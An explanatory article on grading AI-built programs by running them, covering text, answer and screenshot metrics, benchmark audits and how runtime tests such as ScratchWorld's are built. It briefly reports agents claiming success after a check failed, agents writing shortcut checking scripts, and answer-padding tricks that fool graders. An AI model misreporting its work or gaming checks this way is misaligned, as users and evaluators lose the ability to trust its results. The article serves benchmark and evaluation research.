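# Grading programs built by AI agents by running them

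## What is graded, and what a grader can get wrong

Execution-based grading tests whether a computer program works by running it and checking what it does. Programmers have long tested their own software this way. The method has become more important since AI systems began to write whole programs, because the people who ask for these programs often never read the code and need another way to tell whether they work. Automatic methods that need fewer resources measure how closely a program's source text, an answer it printed or a picture of its screen resembles a reference, without using the program itself.

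### From request to candidate

An agent is a language model that works in steps, using tools such as a shell (a window for typing commands), an editor or a browser. Someone gives it a written request, sometimes with design drawings or documentation attached. The model chooses an action, such as writing a file or running a command. Software called the scaffold carries out the action and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next action. This loop can last for minutes or days. At the end, the agent submits source files, usually with instructions for building and starting the program. This submission is called the candidate.

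Candidates can be very large. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a project at the AI company Anthropic in which 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates C source code into code a machine can run. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux operating system kernel. Few people would check that much code by reading it, and Carlini put most of the human effort into the agents' tests and feedback.

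An agent's closing message is poor evidence that it completed the task. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent announces "Your flight has been booked", but it has succeeded only if the airline's database now holds a reservation. In *VISTA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 14 agent systems the designs of web and phone applications to build. In 8.3% of the records of their work, an agent reported success after a check had failed.

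A separate piece of software, the evaluation harness, sets up the task, runs the agent, runs the tests and records the results. As Anthropic points out, the results measure the model and the scaffold together. The same model may submit a different program in a different scaffold.

### A to-do list with a dead button

A grader is a function that takes a candidate and returns a verdict, usually pass or fail but sometimes a number. Graders differ mainly in the evidence they use, which matters even for a simple program. Suppose an agent is asked to build a to-do list on a web page. When the user types a task and presses Add, the task should appear in the list and still be there after the user reloads the page. The agent submits a page with a heading, a text box and a neat Add button, but the button has no code behind it, so pressing it does nothing.

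A grader that matches text compares the candidate's source code with that of a known solution. *BLEU*, a measure from machine translation, counts the short runs of words that the two texts share; *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics* (2025) classes it among the measures that never execute the code. If a task has a single printed answer, the grader can compare that instead, either character by character or with some tolerance. The to-do list has no such answer, so the grader can only compare source code. If the agent's page matches the known solution except for a missing line that connects the button to an action, it scores high even though the button does nothing. A working to-do list written in a different programming style would share far less text and score lower.

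In screenshot comparison, the grader opens the page, takes a picture of it, and measures how closely it matches a design or a picture of a reference page. It compares the images either pixel by pixel or with a model such as CLIP, which turns each image into a list of numbers that can be compared. An unpressed button looks the same whether or not it works, so the broken to-do list gets close to full marks. *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers studies in which pages reached a CLIP similarity of 0.71 to 0.79 to their targets, but only 20% to 52% of the interactions on them succeeded.

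Guo and colleagues measured the gap control by control. Human annotators had marked where each control in a design belongs and what it should do, and the evaluator looked for that control in the running application and tried it. In an audit of 12 systems, 90.1% of the web applications had at least one control that did not respond. That figure may be too high, because the automatic verdicts agreed with human inspection in 88% of cases and the web applications average more than 300 annotated components each, so a few mistaken probes could flag a working application. The average scores are more reliable and also show a gap, at 0.642 out of 1 for having the controls in place and 0.543 for having them work.

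The third method is the runtime test, which starts the candidate, gives it inputs and checks what it does. Most of what follows is about this method. For the to-do list, a script opens the page in a browser, types "buy milk", presses Add and checks that the list holds one entry with the text "buy milk". Such a check is called an assertion. It either holds or fails, and here it fails. A second assertion could check that the entry is still there after a reload.

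The source of the expected result, one entry reading "buy milk", is called the oracle. Here the oracle is the written request, as the test's author understood it. An oracle can also be a person who judges the result, or a reference program, which is a working program whose behaviour counts as correct. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) uses reference programs. Agents receive a finished program and its documentation, but not its source code, and have to write a new program that behaves the same way. The tests compare the two programs' printed output, the files they write and their exit codes (numbers that signal success or failure). The tests never inspect the new program's source code, so the agent may choose any language and internal design.

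In *ProgramBench*, those tests are hidden from the agents. An agent that could read the to-do test might build a page that shows "buy milk" whatever the user types. Agents also write their own tests, which help them find mistakes, but an agent that misreads the request can repeat the misreading in both the program and the test. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes agents that rebuilt standard command-line utilities from specifications. The agents' tests did not always cover a feature's full behaviour. For *make*, a tool that assembles software from its source files, the researchers got much stronger evidence by using the rebuilt version to build real software. They concluded that for large programs the limiting factor was now verification rather than writing code.

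A language model can also judge the program from any of this evidence. It can read the source, look at the screenshot, or act as a testing agent, operating the finished program through its interface as a user would. A more capable judge doesn't help much with the dead button if it sees only a screenshot, because a screenshot doesn't show whether a button works.

### False accepts and false rejects

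A grader can make two kinds of error. One is a false accept, where it passes a faulty program, as the screenshot grader does when it passes the program with the dead button. The other is a false reject, where it fails a correct program. Suppose another agent submits a working to-do list with a button labeled "Add task", but the test script looks for a button labeled exactly "Add". The script finds no button to press and fails the program, even though the request didn't specify the label.

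Running the program therefore does not guarantee a fair grade. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, describes a task that asked for lines of a table of contents in an exact format. The task's example began with one space, but the hidden tests required two, so an agent that followed the instructions exactly failed. The audit also found tests that check so little of the requested feature that incomplete work can pass.

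Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, put the two errors into formal terms. They use "oracle" for the whole judging procedure, expected result and comparison together. Let *a* be a record of what a tester did to a program and how the program responded. The oracle *D* maps *a* to true (acceptable) or false, and it may have no answer for some records. Beside it stands an imaginary oracle *G*, the ground truth, which always has the right answer. Then:

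- *D* is sound if *D(a)* implies *G(a)*: whatever it accepts really is acceptable, so there are no false accepts.
- *D* is complete if *G(a)* implies *D(a)*: it accepts everything that is acceptable, so there are no false rejects.

Either property is easy to achieve alone, since an oracle that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Barr and colleagues say that in general no oracle can have both, though they allow for treating a human judgement as correct by definition.

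These definitions apply to one record of behaviour at a time, but a grader has to judge a whole program. A test suite can therefore be right about every run and still pass a faulty program.

### Why a pass proves less than a failure

A correct program works for every input it could receive. One failed run is therefore enough to show that a program is incorrect, provided the test itself is right, but a successful run shows only that the program worked that time. For example, a test script that adds "buy milk" to a to-do app may pass an app that loses every task with an apostrophe in it, or one that breaks when the user adds a second task.

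Edsger Dijkstra made the classic version of this argument in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), using the example of a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2<sup>54</sup> possible pairs, about 18 quadrillion. Each multiplication took some tens of microseconds on the machine in question, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Faster hardware shortens that, but a to-do list accepts text of any length and button presses in any order, so the possible combinations are endless. A tester can only try a sample, and in a lecture, *On the reliability of programs*, Dijkstra warns that sampling will miss whole classes of critical cases. Hence his well-known remark that testing can be used to show "the presence of bugs, but never to show ...".

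The more parts a program has, the more likely it is to contain a fault. If each of a program's *N* parts is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the whole program is right with probability *p<sup>N</sup>*. A program with a thousand parts, each 99.9% likely to be right, has about a 37% chance of having no faults.

Dijkstra's answer to the limits of testing was to reason about a program's structure, ideally to the point of proof. The tests in *ProgramBench* deliberately ignore the source code so that any design can pass. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a finite suite "necessarily under-approximates" what the reference program does, even though their median task has 770 tests. Carlini's compiler, for example, passed 99% of most compiler test suites but still could not build some real projects.

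If a program must pass every test, adding a test can only turn passes into fails. A new test may therefore remove some false accepts, but if the test is wrong, it adds false rejects that further tests cannot remove.

### Who relies on the verdicts

Benchmark makers are the most visible users of these verdicts. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, and the verdicts on those tasks determine each model's published score. The companies that develop the models then use the scores. OpenAI reports benchmark results with each model release and says that they inform its deployment and safety decisions, including those under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling severe risks from its models. It withdrew its earlier advice to use SWE-Bench Pro after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. False accepts overstate a model's capability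 and false rejects understate it. Understating it is probably the worse mistake when the decision is about dangerous abilities.

Agents also use verdicts to decide what to do next while they work. Carlini's agents, which ran on Claude, worked without supervision and relied on test results for direction, so the verifier had to be "nearly perfect, otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem."

Model training depends most heavily on a grader's verdicts. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, the grader's verdict becomes a reward, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. A false accept in a benchmark makes one entry in a table wrong, but in training, a grader that passes Add buttons that do nothing would teach the model to produce them. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes about 800,000 programming tasks in more than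 nine languages, each with tests that a machine can run. To make them, the team planted bugs in existing software, keeping a bug only if it made the software's tests fail and removing it fixed the failure. The team filtered its training examples for web pages with a model that judged screenshots and a browser script that checked whether the page's functions worked.

Qwen Team built tasks from real bug fixes and had agents write the checking scripts, which had to tell the faulty version of a program from the repaired one. Some agents took superficial shortcuts, so the team had to add automatic detection to throw out scripts that did not work.

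## Comparing source text, answers and screenshots

Surface matching treats a program's resemblance to a reference as evidence that the program works. This evidence is weakest for source code, because that is where correct programs can differ most.

### Source text

The strictest comparison is exact match, which passes a program only if its text is identical to the reference. If the reference is correct, exact match never accepts a wrong program. But it rejects almost every correct one, because renaming a single variable is enough to fail. Researchers who wanted a less strict measure mostly used BLEU, which *CodeBLEU* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020) describes as the most popular measure for generated code.

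BLEU splits both texts into tokens, which in code are names, numbers and symbols. For each run length *n* from 1 to 4, *p<sub>n</sub>* is the share of the candidate's runs of *n* tokens that also occur in the reference. A run counts at most as often as it occurs in the reference, so repeating a matching phrase earns nothing. The score is

BLEU = *BP* × (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × *p*<sub>3</sub> × *p*<sub>4</sub>)<sup>1/4</sup>

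*BP* is a brevity penalty, which keeps very short candidates from scoring well on a few safe matches. For a candidate of *c* tokens and a reference of *r* tokens, *BP* is 1 when *c* is larger than *r*, and *e*<sup>1−*r*/*c*</sup> otherwise.

Take a Python function that adds up a list of prices in whole cents:

```
def total(prices):
    s = 0
    for p in prices:
        s = s + p
    return s
```

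Python has a built-in function for sums, so a programmer could write this instead and get the same result for every list:

```
def total(prices):
    return sum(prices)
```

Now suppose someone copies the reference but types a minus sign in the fourth line, giving `s = s - p`. For prices of 250 and 199, this copy returns −449 instead of 449. The BLEU scores against the reference are:

| Candidate | *p*<sub>1</sub> | *p*<sub>2</sub> | *p*<sub>3</sub> | *p*<sub>4</sub> | *BP* | BLEU | Works? |
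|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite with `sum` | 8/11 | 5/10 | 4/9 | 3/8 | 0.40 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Copy with minus sign | 20/21 | 18/20 | 16/19 | 14/18 | 1 | 0.87 | No |

The wrong sign in the broken copy affects only the sequences of text that contain it. The rewrite shares few long sequences with the reference. It is also about half as long, and the brevity penalty alone lowers its score by 60%. If the pass mark is low enough for the rewrite to pass, the broken copy passes too.

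Ren and colleagues tried to make the comparison more sensitive to structure. Their measure, CodeBLEU, is a weighted average of four scores. The first is ordinary BLEU, and the second is an overlap of single tokens in which keywords such as `return` count five times as much. The third compares syntax trees, which show how the parts of a program nest, for example an assignment inside a loop. It is the fraction of the reference's sub-trees that also occur in the candidate. It ignores the leaves of the tree, where the names are, so renaming a variable does not change this score. The fourth is the same fraction for data flows, the links that record which variables each value comes from.

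These additions help in some cases. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, a function that should return an average returns the wrong variable. It gets a BLEU score of 95 out of 100 and a perfect tree score, but its data flow differs from the reference's. In another, a correct copy with one renamed variable scores 76 on BLEU and 88 on CodeBLEU, though a human expert would give it 100.

None of CodeBLEU's four measures lowers the score much for the minus sign. The tree comparison ignores leaves, and an operator is also a leaf, so the two trees match completely. The data flows match too, because the variable `s` still gets its value from `s` and `p`. The broken copy's score rises from 0.87 under BLEU to 0.96 under CodeBLEU with equal weights, and to 0.98 with the weights given in *Out of the BLEU* (2022), which put 80% on trees and data flows. The working rewrite has no loop and no running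 total, so it lacks most of the reference's sub-trees and flows.

One contrived function doesn't show how often this happens in code that models write. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) had the data to measure this in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. The paper, mostly by OpenAI researchers, introduced Codex, a model trained on public code, and HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. Each problem gives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do. An average of 7.7 unit tests per problem call the finished function and check what it returns. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt per problem.

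Chen and colleagues then calculated a BLEU score for every solution and compared the solutions that passed the tests with those that failed. On each problem, the two groups' scores overlapped considerably, and failing solutions often scored higher than passing ones. Some faulty solutions probably passed because there were so few tests. Even so, BLEU was a poor measure of correctness, because a solution that fails a correct test certainly behaves differently from the reference, and many such solutions scored well. *VerilogEval* (2023) found the same overlap in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits.

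Before 2021, researchers had already used unit tests to grade code translated from another language or written from pseudocode. That year, Chen and colleagues argued for using them whenever a model writes code from a description, partly because developers already judge code that way. *CodeForge-MA* (2026) still follows HumanEval's protocol for its main score and never uses CodeBLEU to choose between models. It does track CodeBLEU during training, because pass-or-fail results are hard to interpret in the early stages and a score that moves smoothly can show whether training is stable.

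### Written answers

Comparing answers can fail even when a question, such as "how many orders were there in May?", has only one right number, because people and models can write that number, or the sentence around it, in many ways. Much of the evidence comes from WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and other websites. Its agents use these websites instead of building programs, but the same problem arises when comparing a program's printed output with an expected string.

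*WebChoreArena* (2025), a later benchmark that follows WebArena's scoring rules, describes three ways of checking text. An exact match accepts only the expected string, while a "must include" check accepts any answer that contains it. A fuzzy match uses a language model to check whether the answer means the same thing as the expected string.

Exact matching, must-include checks and language model judges can all misgrade an answer. One WebArena task asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport, and the right answer is 63 minutes. An exact match or a must-include check for "63 minutes" would reject "1 hour 3 minutes", and the must-include check would also accept a reply that listed every duration from 1 to 100 minutes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a language model judge accepted an agent's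 reply that the walk takes 45 minutes and the drive 8, which adds up to 53.

The same paper tried the list-everything trick on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents that checks a database and sometimes looks for required words in the reply. An agent that printed all the data it could find passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. An agent that did nothing passed 38% and 6%, because some tasks require no change to the database. Most of the first agent's passes therefore didn't depend on text matching.

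Auditors have measured false rejects more closely. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran GPT 5.5 on 165 WebArena tasks in four set-ups, and people reviewed every run that the automatic grader had failed. They overturned 9 to 14 failures per set-up, which raised the success rates by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Common causes of these false rejects were strict formatting rules, changes to a website that the grader missed, and runs in which the agent got the correct result but then took the wrong closing action.

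These errors affected some set-ups more than others, so they distorted comparisons as well as totals. In one pair of runs, an agent passed 49 tasks when limited to 15 actions and 43 when limited to 25, which made the extra actions look harmful. After human review, the counts were 58 and 57.

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. On WebArena, 5 of 23 were false rejects. In one, the agent was marked as failing even though it had correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book. WorkArena, which checks records in business software, had no false rejects in 24 runs. Checking a program's data was not consistently safer than checking text, though. AssistantBench, which compares answers with a reference, also had no false rejects in 23 runs, while OSWorld, which checks the final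 state of a computer, had 8 in 57. The samples are small, so WebArena's true false-reject rate among recorded failures could be anywhere from about 10% to 42%, using a standard 95% interval.

Both audits looked only at failures, so neither could find false accepts. *cotomi Act* (2026) reports both kinds of error in WebArena's scoring, and its developers had three people check every automatic verdict. Their agent completed 80.4% of a 179-task selection, and humans completed 78.2%. This 2.2-point lead is smaller than any of the corrections Gan and colleagues made, so the choice of grader could have determined whether the agent or the humans scored higher.

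Some of the problems are easy to fix. The string checks in *TimeWarp* (2026) ignore differences in capitals, accents and spacing, and they match only whole words, so "10" no longer matches part of "100". To handle answers that differ in wording, *Surfer 2* (2025) replaced WebArena's string checks with a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges. This allows harmless rewording, but the models can still misread an answer.

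*WebArena Verified* audited all 812 tasks and made the string checks more precise instead. The revised benchmark reduced false rejects by about 11% for the agent tested. In an example from the documentation, ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, an agent reports monthly orders for "Jan", "Feb" and "March". The grader converts each to the month's full name, then requires an exact match. The request specifies the answer's format, so the agent doesn't have to guess. Agents must also state what kind of task they carried out. The original benchmark passed an agent that opened the right page but never reported the data the user wanted, and the new one fails it.

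Exact matching cannot grade open-ended questions, so the auditors rewrote them. ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation* shows how a question about the main criticisms of a product became a request for the titles of all its reviews with two stars or fewer. The grader can check the new answer reliably, but finding it requires filtering the reviews rather than the judgement that the old question required.

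### Screenshots

Comparing screenshots avoids the problem of different source code, because two pages written in different ways can look the same. The simplest measure is pixel difference, the average gap between the colours at each position in the two screenshots. It is very sensitive to layout, so a heading that is ten pixels too tall shifts everything below it and worsens the score across the whole page. A wrong digit in a price barely changes the score, because on a page of 1,280 by 720 pixels it might cover 160 of 921,600 pixels, or less than 0.02%.

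Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of the two pictures. For matching windows *x* and *y*,

SSIM = [(2μ<sub>*x*</sub>μ<sub>*y*</sub> + *C*<sub>1</sub>)(2σ<sub>*xy*</sub> + *C*<sub>2</sub>)] / [(μ<sub>*x*</sub><sup>2</sup> + μ<sub>*y*</sub><sup>2</sup> + *C*<sub>1</sub>)(σ<sub>*x*</sub><sup>2</sup> + σ<sub>*y*</sub><sup>2</sup> + *C*<sub>2</sub>)]

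Here μ is a window's average brightness, σ<sup>2</sup> its variance, and σ<sub>*xy*</sub> the covariance of the two windows. The small constants *C*<sub>1</sub> and *C*<sub>2</sub> prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1, and the grader averages the window scores over the page. SSIM penalizes a slight change in brightness less than pixel difference does, but it also compares windows at the same positions, so a shifted layout still scores badly.

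Embedding similarity depends less on position. CLIP or a similar model converts the two pictures into vectors *u* and *v*, and the grader calculates the cosine of the angle between them as *u*·*v* / (|*u*||*v*|). Pictures with similar content get a value close to 1.

Si, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Design2Code*, built a widely copied set of measures around this idea. Their benchmark gave models screenshots of 484 real web pages and asked for code that would reproduce them. Before calculating the CLIP score, the grader masked all the text and resized the pictures to squares. Four other scores covered the details that CLIP misses. A text detector found the blocks of text on both pages, and the grader paired blocks with similar wording. It then measured:

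- **Blocks:** the area of the paired blocks as a share of the area of all blocks, which falls if the candidate leaves out text or invents it.
- **Text:** twice the number of characters that two paired blocks share, divided by the total number of characters in both.
- **Position:** 1 minus the horizontal or vertical distance between the blocks' centres, whichever is larger, as a fraction of the page.
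- **Colour:** how different the text colours look to the human eye, by a standard formula.

The results show why CLIP had to be combined with other measures. GPT-4o, the best model, scored 93 out of 100 on blocks and 90 on CLIP. Idefics2, a much weaker model, scored 12 on blocks in its worst run but still got 78 on CLIP. A page can therefore score in the high seventies on CLIP while lacking most of its text.

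The detailed scores also barely drop for small errors that matter to a user. Suppose a shopping cart should display "Total: $41.00" but displays "Total: $47.00". Twelve of the 13 characters match, so the text score for that block is 0.92. If the page's 20 other blocks are perfect, the average is 0.996. The CLIP score doesn't change, because the grader has masked the text.

Si and colleagues tested their measures against human preferences. Given two attempts at the same page, a formula combining the five scores correctly predicted 79.9% of the time which one people would find closer to the original. Better text scores went with slightly lower human preference, and the researchers concluded that people pay more attention to layout and colour than to exact wording. People were judging resemblance, so their approval is weak evidence that a page's content is right. All the pages were static, and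 the researchers noted that graders would also have to consider interactive functions in dynamic pages.

*ScreenCoder* (2025) used the same measures on 3,000 pages, but most benchmarks for complete web applications now use other methods. *WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 other benchmarks, and in 13 of them a script, a person or a model operates the application. *WebCraftBench* itself consists of 369 written requests from users, which have no reference pictures.

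A vision model can work without a reference picture, because it can judge a screenshot against the written request. It can also notice overlapping text or a wrong total in a shopping cart. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, such a model scores visual aesthetics, one of three measures. One assessment of the screenshots lists strengths, another lists defects, and a final judge weighs them. The judge's scores vary, so the benchmark runs it five times and averages the middle three scores. The other two scores, for usability and for meeting the request, draw on records of the application in use.

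### Why one frame is not enough

A screenshot shows a program in one state, but whether the program works depends on how it moves from one state to the next. A grader given only a screenshot therefore misses the Add button that does nothing when clicked.

Lost data is invisible for the same reason, since a task that exists only in the browser's temporary memory looks exactly like a saved one until the user reloads the page. A correct total is also weak evidence that a calculation works, because the agent may have copied "$41.00" from the design. That fault appears only when the user changes a quantity and the total stays the same. In *See, Plan, Snap* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), agents build small games and other programs in Scratch, a programming language for children, and the tests read characters' coordinates and the values of variables while the program runs.

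A grader that reads the source code as well as the screenshot can still miss faults that make a program unusable. Liu and colleagues give the example of a broken button on an application's first page. The code for the features behind that button may be present and correct, so a grader that reads the code gives credit for features no user can reach. More screenshots help only if something operates the program between them, and a grader that does this is already running a test.

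### When resemblance is the right measure

Surface matching remains attractive because it needs few resources and is easy to repeat. Comparing source text doesn't involve running the candidate program, so it needs no sandbox to contain harmful code. It also needs no compiler, which is one reason Ren and colleagues preferred CodeBLEU to execution, and it works on fragments that can't run on their own. The same two files always get the same BLEU score. Screenshots need a browser to draw the page, but anyone can later repeat the measurement from the saved images if the grader uses a fixed formula.

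Comparison is also the right method when the user asked for a particular appearance or wording. If a client wants a page that reproduces a designer's drawing, the difference between the two images is close to what the client cares about. Si and colleagues asked people whether one model's pages could replace the originals in appearance and content, and they said yes for 49% of the pages. Testing button presses could not have produced that figure. If a page must carry a legal notice word for word, the correct check is an exact match, not a judge that accepts rewording.

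Most applications have to look right and work. *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* proposes a shared evaluation harness that would render each page, replay a fixed series of actions, and report separate scores for visual resemblance and execution. With separate scores, a page's good appearance would not make up for a button that doesn't work.

Runtime tests also compare strings. A test of the function `total` might call it with the prices 250 and 199, convert the result to text and compare it with "449". The rewrite with `sum` passes and the copy with the minus sign fails, whereas BLEU ranks them the other way round. The test uses exact match, the crudest method of comparison. It works here because the string is the program's output for an input the tester chose, and every correct version of the function must give the same output.

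However, the weaknesses of string checks still apply. A must-include check for "449" would accept "-449". The choice of input matters just as much. All three versions return 0 for an empty list of prices, so a test that used only that input would pass the broken one.

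## How a runtime test runs and judges a program

Checking the function `total` takes one call and one comparison. An interactive application takes more work because the harness has to build, start and operate it before comparing any result. A mistake at any of these steps can fail a correct program or pass a faulty one.

### One test from start to finish

Suppose an agent submits a to-do list app with a small server that stores the tasks in a database. The test adds "buy milk" and checks that exactly one new entry appears.

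The harness first builds the candidate by installing the libraries it needs and compiling its code. It should do this in a clean environment, because the agent's own environment may contain things the submission lacks, such as a library the agent installed by hand. In *ProgramDistill* (2026), where agents edit web applications to match a running reference, the verifier applies the submission to a clean copy of the project, rebuilds it and resets its stored data. It never reuses the agent's browser session. A good program can fail a clean build, for example if the build has to download a library and the sandbox has no internet connection.

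Next, the harness launches the program. For the to-do list, it starts the server and opens the page in a headless browser, which runs without a visible window. Many harnesses do this with Playwright, Microsoft's tool for controlling browsers from a script. A server needs a moment before it accepts connections, so a test that opens the page too early gets an error and fails a working program. *WorldCoder-Bench* (2026), which tests interactive 3D scenes, uses the same browser settings and graphics library version for every run so that an update can't change the results. It also labels programs that crash on loading separately from programs that load but then work incorrectly.

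The test then needs a known starting state. If an earlier test left "buy milk" in the database, a check that the list contains "buy milk" passes even when the Add button doesn't work. *ProSoftArena* (2026), which grades agents on their use of professional software, restores a saved snapshot of the whole computer before each task, then opens the application with the right files. A test can reach some features only after several earlier actions. *WebRISE* (2026), a benchmark for generated web pages, reaches the state it needs by replaying steps that have already worked. If a page can't reach that state, the benchmark records this separately from a fault in the feature under test.

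Now the script types "buy milk" and presses Add. It can click at the button's position on the screen, as a user would, or send the click directly to the button. The direct method is less likely to miss, but it works even when a pop-up covers the button and no user could press it.

The server takes time to save the task and update the page, so the script has to wait. A fixed pause may be too short on a busy machine and wastes time on a fast one. A better script checks the page repeatedly until the entry appears or a time limit expires. That doesn't work for something that should not happen, such as a second copy of the entry appearing, because it could still happen after the check. The test's author has to decide how long to watch. Whisker, a testing framework described in *Automated Test Generation for Scratch Programs* (2022), can time its inputs by the program's steps instead. One of its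 tests holds down the left arrow key for 10 steps of a game.

That test then checks that the player's bowl has not moved to the right. A bowl that never moves also passes, so the test needs a second assertion that the bowl has moved left. It often helps to record the state before and after an action and check the difference, as *WorldCoder-Bench* does. *CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a game to repair in which picking up one item changed the counter from 0/2 to 2/2. An assertion that the number goes up would pass the broken game, so the test has to check that it goes up by one.

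Every test also needs a time limit, because a stuck program would otherwise hold up the harness forever. Servers and many games run until someone stops them, so the test can't wait for the program to end. When the limit expires, the harness records a failure, even if the program would have given the right answer a second later.

Finally, the harness stops the program and removes its data. If it leaves the old server running, the next candidate's test may connect to that server and grade the wrong program.

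### A ScratchWorld script, line by line

Scratch programs consist of blocks that snap together. Each character or object on the stage, known as a sprite, has its own blocks. ScratchWorld, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in *See, Plan, Snap*, has 83 tasks in which agents assemble or change such programs. In 20 of them the agent creates an interactive project, in 20 it repairs a bug, in 18 it adds a feature, and in 25 it implements a calculation such as sorting a list. (Lin and Zhang (2026), in *ScratchWorld*, use the same name for an unrelated benchmark of whether models can work out what a program will do.)

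Scratch runs in a web browser, where software called the Scratch virtual machine (VM) executes the blocks and keeps track of positions, variables and speech bubbles. This VM is not an isolated computer. ScratchWorld's test scripts connect to the VM through Playwright.

One task asks for a program that starts when the user clicks the green flag, Scratch's start button. It must ask "What is your name?" and then make the character Sprite1 say exactly what the user typed, for 2 seconds. Four blocks are enough, counting the "answer" block that fits inside the "say" block:

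```
when green flag clicked
ask "What is your name?" and wait
say (answer) for 2 seconds
```

Zhang and colleagues published a simplified version of the script that grades this task. In outline, it works like this:

```
test answer: "TestUser123"
time limit: 25 seconds

each time a sprite speaks:
    skip it unless the speaker is Sprite1
    first text with both "name" and "?":
        record the question
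        half a second later, send the test answer
    text identical to the test answer, after sending it:
        record the echo and finish

click the green flag
```

The first two lines set the test answer and the time limit. An odd name like "TestUser123" works well as the answer because an agent is unlikely to have written it into its program. If Sprite1 says it, the program almost certainly got it from the test.

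The script then attaches a listener, a function that runs every time a sprite speaks. When a visible sprite asks a question in Scratch, the question appears in a speech bubble, so one listener can catch both the question and the reply. The script attaches the listener before clicking the green flag because otherwise it could miss a question that appears immediately.

To check the question, the script converts the text to lower case and looks for the word "name" and a question mark, so both the task's wording and "Name?" pass. Half a second later, the script sends "TestUser123" straight to the VM, as if a user had typed it.

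The script accepts only an exact match, as the task requires, so a reply of "Hello TestUser123" fails. If a matching reply arrives within 25 seconds, the script ends with a pass. Otherwise, it returns a failure with the reason "Timeout".

At the end, the script cancels its timer but doesn't remove the listener or stop the program. The harness has to do both before the next test, for instance by reloading the page. *vm api*, a guide to the VM's commands, lists `stopAll` for ending every running script and sound.

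The script also records three results for partial credit: whether the question appeared, whether the script sent an answer, and whether the reply matched. The second reflects the script's action more than the program's. In the published version, a timeout discards all three, so a program that displays the question but never responds gets the same result as an empty program.

### A faulty program that passes and a correct one that fails

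The script finishes as soon as the reply appears and never measures how long it stays on the screen. It therefore accepts this program:

```
when green flag clicked
ask "What is your name?" and wait
say (answer) for 0.1 seconds
```

A program passes even if the reply disappears before anyone can read it or stays up forever. The script could catch both faults by checking again one second after the reply appears, when the bubble should still be there, and after three seconds, when it should be gone. This would make the test three seconds longer, and a very slow machine might still disrupt the timing.

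The script sends the answer straight to the VM without checking that the user has a box to type in. A program that shows the question with an ordinary "say" block, which gives the user no way to answer, might also pass.

For the opposite error, consider a program that asks its question from the Stage, the backdrop behind the sprites, which can have blocks of its own:

```
Stage:
    when green flag clicked
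    ask "What is your name?" and wait
    broadcast "answered"

Sprite1:
    when I receive "answered"
    say (answer) for 2 seconds
```

All sprites can read the answer, so when the program asks for a name, the user types it and Sprite1 displays it for 2 seconds. But when the Stage or a hidden sprite asks a question, Scratch displays it above the input box instead of in a speech bubble, as GeeksforGeeks' *Ask(), Wait() and Answer() Block in Scratch Programming* explains. The script's listener never receives the question, so the script never sends an answer, and the program waits until the 25 seconds run out.

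The task names Sprite1 as the speaker of the reply but doesn't name who asks the question. This program is only arguably correct, because a strict reader could object that Sprite1 must be meant to ask it, as the only character in the project. But people do build programs this way. On the Scratch forum in 2014, TheLogFather, shoresbeep and deck26 suggested asking from a hidden sprite or the backdrop to avoid a speech bubble.

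Agents probably submit few programs like these two, since the four-block solution is obvious. Zhang and colleagues checked every script against a correct project and a broken one, but for a task like this they made the broken one by removing blocks, which wouldn't reveal a wrong duration.

Other ScratchWorld tests have to allow for more variation. In a Pong game, the script moves the mouse to five positions, and the paddle must follow to within 10 pixels. In another task, copies of a jellyfish appear at random places along the bottom of the stage and rise to the top. The test can't check for particular coordinates, so it checks that at least three copies appear, that their horizontal positions differ, and that two of them rise at least 50 pixels.

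A test can also save time by writing values directly into the program. One task is to repair a circuit simulation in which the bulb never lights. In the original program, users drag a battery, a switch and a bulb together. Instead of dragging them, the test sets the variable that counts connections to 3, turns the switch on and checks the bulb. It would therefore pass a program whose bulb works but whose parts no longer connect when a user drags them.

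The test inputs can also be too narrow. A test might run a program that checks for palindromes, texts that read the same backwards, on "radar", "hello" and "12321". A program that compares only the first and last characters would get all three right but wrongly call "river" a palindrome.

### What ScratchWorld's tests showed about the agents

Agents attempted the 83 tasks in two ways. In one, they received a text description of the blocks and used high-level commands, such as a command to connect two blocks. In the other, they received a screenshot with a numbered list of the items on it, and had to drag blocks into place with the mouse and type in values.

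Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best all-pass rate both with commands (78.31%, or 65 tasks) and with mouse and keyboard (14.46%, or 12 tasks). For the mouse-and-keyboard result, it used AWM, a scaffold that reuses procedures from earlier successes. Without AWM, it completed only 8.43% of the tasks by mouse and keyboard.

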